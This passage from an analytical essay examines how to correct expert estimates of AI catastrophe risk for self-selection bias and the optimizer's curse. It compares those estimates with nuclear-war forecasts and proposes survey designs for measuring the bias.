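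The method of averaging also matters. Averaging the log-odds is suitable if both figures are noisy estimates of the same quantity. If someone thinks that one group is right and the other wrong, and that each is equally likely to be the right one, the probability to act on is the plain average of the two figures.

| Figures combined | Average in log-odds | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 5% | 12% | 15% |
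| 25% and the superforecasters' 0.38% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The choice of averaging method hardly matters when the two estimates are 25% and 5%, but when they are 25% and 0.38% it changes the result almost fourfold, about as much as correcting for selection does. A plain average of two estimates is always at least half the higher one, so someone who gives the specialists an even chance of being right can't get below 12.5%, however confident the sceptics are.

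### Other causes have specialists too

Lowering the risk estimate from 25% to 5% reduces AI's score in 80,000 Hours' scoring by about 1.4 points, enough to erase a one-point lead over the next cause but not a two-point lead. Lowering it to the corrected figure of 12% reduces the score by only about 0.6 points.

Estimates of other risks may also need correcting for selection, because people who fear pandemics or nuclear war have a reason to study them. The table compares median forecasts of human extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It uses the superforecasters' medians as the corrected figures, although superforecasters have their own biases.

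| Figures used | AI | Nuclear war | Scale of AI compared with nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists for both | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 times |
| Superforecasters for AI, specialists for nuclear war | 0.38% | 0.55% | 0.7 times |
| Superforecasters for both | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5.1 times |

Correcting only the AI estimate for selection ranks nuclear war above AI. Correcting both estimates gives almost the same ratio as correcting neither, because specialists' estimates exceeded superforecasters' by similar factors on both subjects. Selection affects a ranking only when it is stronger for one cause than for another. It may well be stronger for AI, since the case for AI risk depends more on argument and less on past events, but critics who claim this need to show it.

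Causes can be treated equally even if their estimates are discounted by different amounts. Estimates of malaria deaths rest on medical records and household surveys, so they depend much less on researchers' opinions than estimates of AI risk do. Comparing the scale of the two problems therefore requires correcting only the AI estimate for selection. Estimates of how much good an extra dollar would do are more exposed to bias for both causes, because the people who make them usually want the funding.

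### The optimizer's curse

Ranking options by their estimated value introduces another bias, even without self-selection. Smith and Winkler showed that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest should expect it to be worth less than estimated. In their example, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates are unbiased, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is, on average, 0.85 too high. This overestimate grows with the number of options, and with 30 it is about two standard deviations, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains.

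The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the original paper's figures, which came from a faulty simulation, but still found this pattern. A cause that really is a hundred times bigger than the others will usually rank first because of its size.

Uneven uncertainty is a bigger problem when comparing causes. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that the value of AI safety research is far more uncertain than the short-term benefit of giving poor people cash. If so, the estimate for AI safety is more likely to be much too high, and people who pick the cause with the highest estimate will choose uncertain causes too often.

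Shrinking estimates toward the average corrects for this. Suppose the true scale of causes typically varies by a factor of ten around the average. Estimates of AI risk are typically off by a factor of ten as well, while estimates for a well-studied disease are off by less than a factor of two (a quarter as much on a logarithmic scale). Both causes are estimated at 100 times the average scale. On the logarithmic scale, the AI estimate gets a weight of one half, which reduces it to 10 times the average, and the disease estimate gets a weight of 0.94, which reduces it to about 76 times. The corrected estimates differ by a factor of more than seven, even though nobody had a biased opinion about either cause.

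These spreads are invented, and finding real ones is the hard part. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that Smith and Winkler's article and a similar one published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method uses the set of options itself to estimate how much they really vary. It works when there are hundreds of comparable options with known results, but there are only a few threats to humanity's survival, and none has caused extinction. The estimates may also share an error. If everyone who studies existential risk is too pessimistic in the same way, the estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war will all be too high, but their order may still be right.

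The curse and self-selection often describe the same mistake. Someone who has already lowered an estimate from 25% to 12% because specialists might be wrong shouldn't also apply a full correction for the curse, because that would double-count the possibility that 25% is too high.

### Measuring the bias

Better data would help more than any of these corrections. ESPAI's $50 payments in 2023 cost at most about $139,000. For the same money, the organisers could offer $700 each to 200 randomly chosen researchers. If 160 of them answered, the range of possible results, with no assumptions about those who didn't answer, would be 20 points wide instead of 85. The share giving at least a 5% chance would have a margin of error of about 8 points. If worried researchers had been twice as likely to answer ESPAI, the corrected share would be 41% instead of 58%, and the new survey could detect that difference.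 It could barely detect the effect if they had been 1.4 times as likely to answer.

Money alone may not get 160 answers. Katja Grace found that offering $100 didn't help, and an email promising $700 might look like a scam. Personal contact through a colleague or a department would probably work better. Given what happened in Norway, the organisers should also vary the payment and the reminders independently. They should record who opened the invitation, to distinguish people who refuse from people who never saw it.

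Chasing a few of the people who didn't answer, as Müller and Bostrom did by email, would be cheaper. A better version would ask one question, about catastrophe, by telephone. The results would then combine as

average = 0.15 × (respondents' average) + 0.85 × (average among those reached later)

The respondents' average was 9%. If 50 randomly chosen non-respondents averaged 5%, the estimate for everyone would be 5.6%. Those 50 people would get 85% of the weight in that estimate, compared with 15% for the original 2,778 respondents, so it would be worth a great deal of effort to get nearly all of the 50 to reply.

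Neither design would measure selection into AI safety itself. For that, researchers need people's risk estimates from before they choose a field. Surveying applicants to a safety training programme, as discussed earlier, would miss anyone who never applied. A better group would be everyone starting a doctorate in computer science at several universities, whatever they plan to work on. Suppose 1,000 students answered and ten later went into AI safety. If selection explained the whole gap between AI researchers and safety leaders, those ten should have started about 1.85 higher in log-odds than their classmates, with a standard error of about 0.43, so even ten people would be enough to tell strong selection from none. Researchers could use the same records to check whether students who feared catastrophe avoided building AI. But the study would take five or ten years to give an answer.

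Testing the arguments would be quicker. Researchers could ask randomly chosen academics, like the well-paid outsiders suggested earlier for the XPT, to spend several weeks on the best cases for and against AI catastrophe. The proportion who ended up worried would be the number missing from the Bayesian calculation. Participants would hear every round of arguments, so none could drop out at the first weak one. Running the same exercise on nuclear war and pandemics would show whether AI specialists differ more from informed outsiders than specialists in those fields do.
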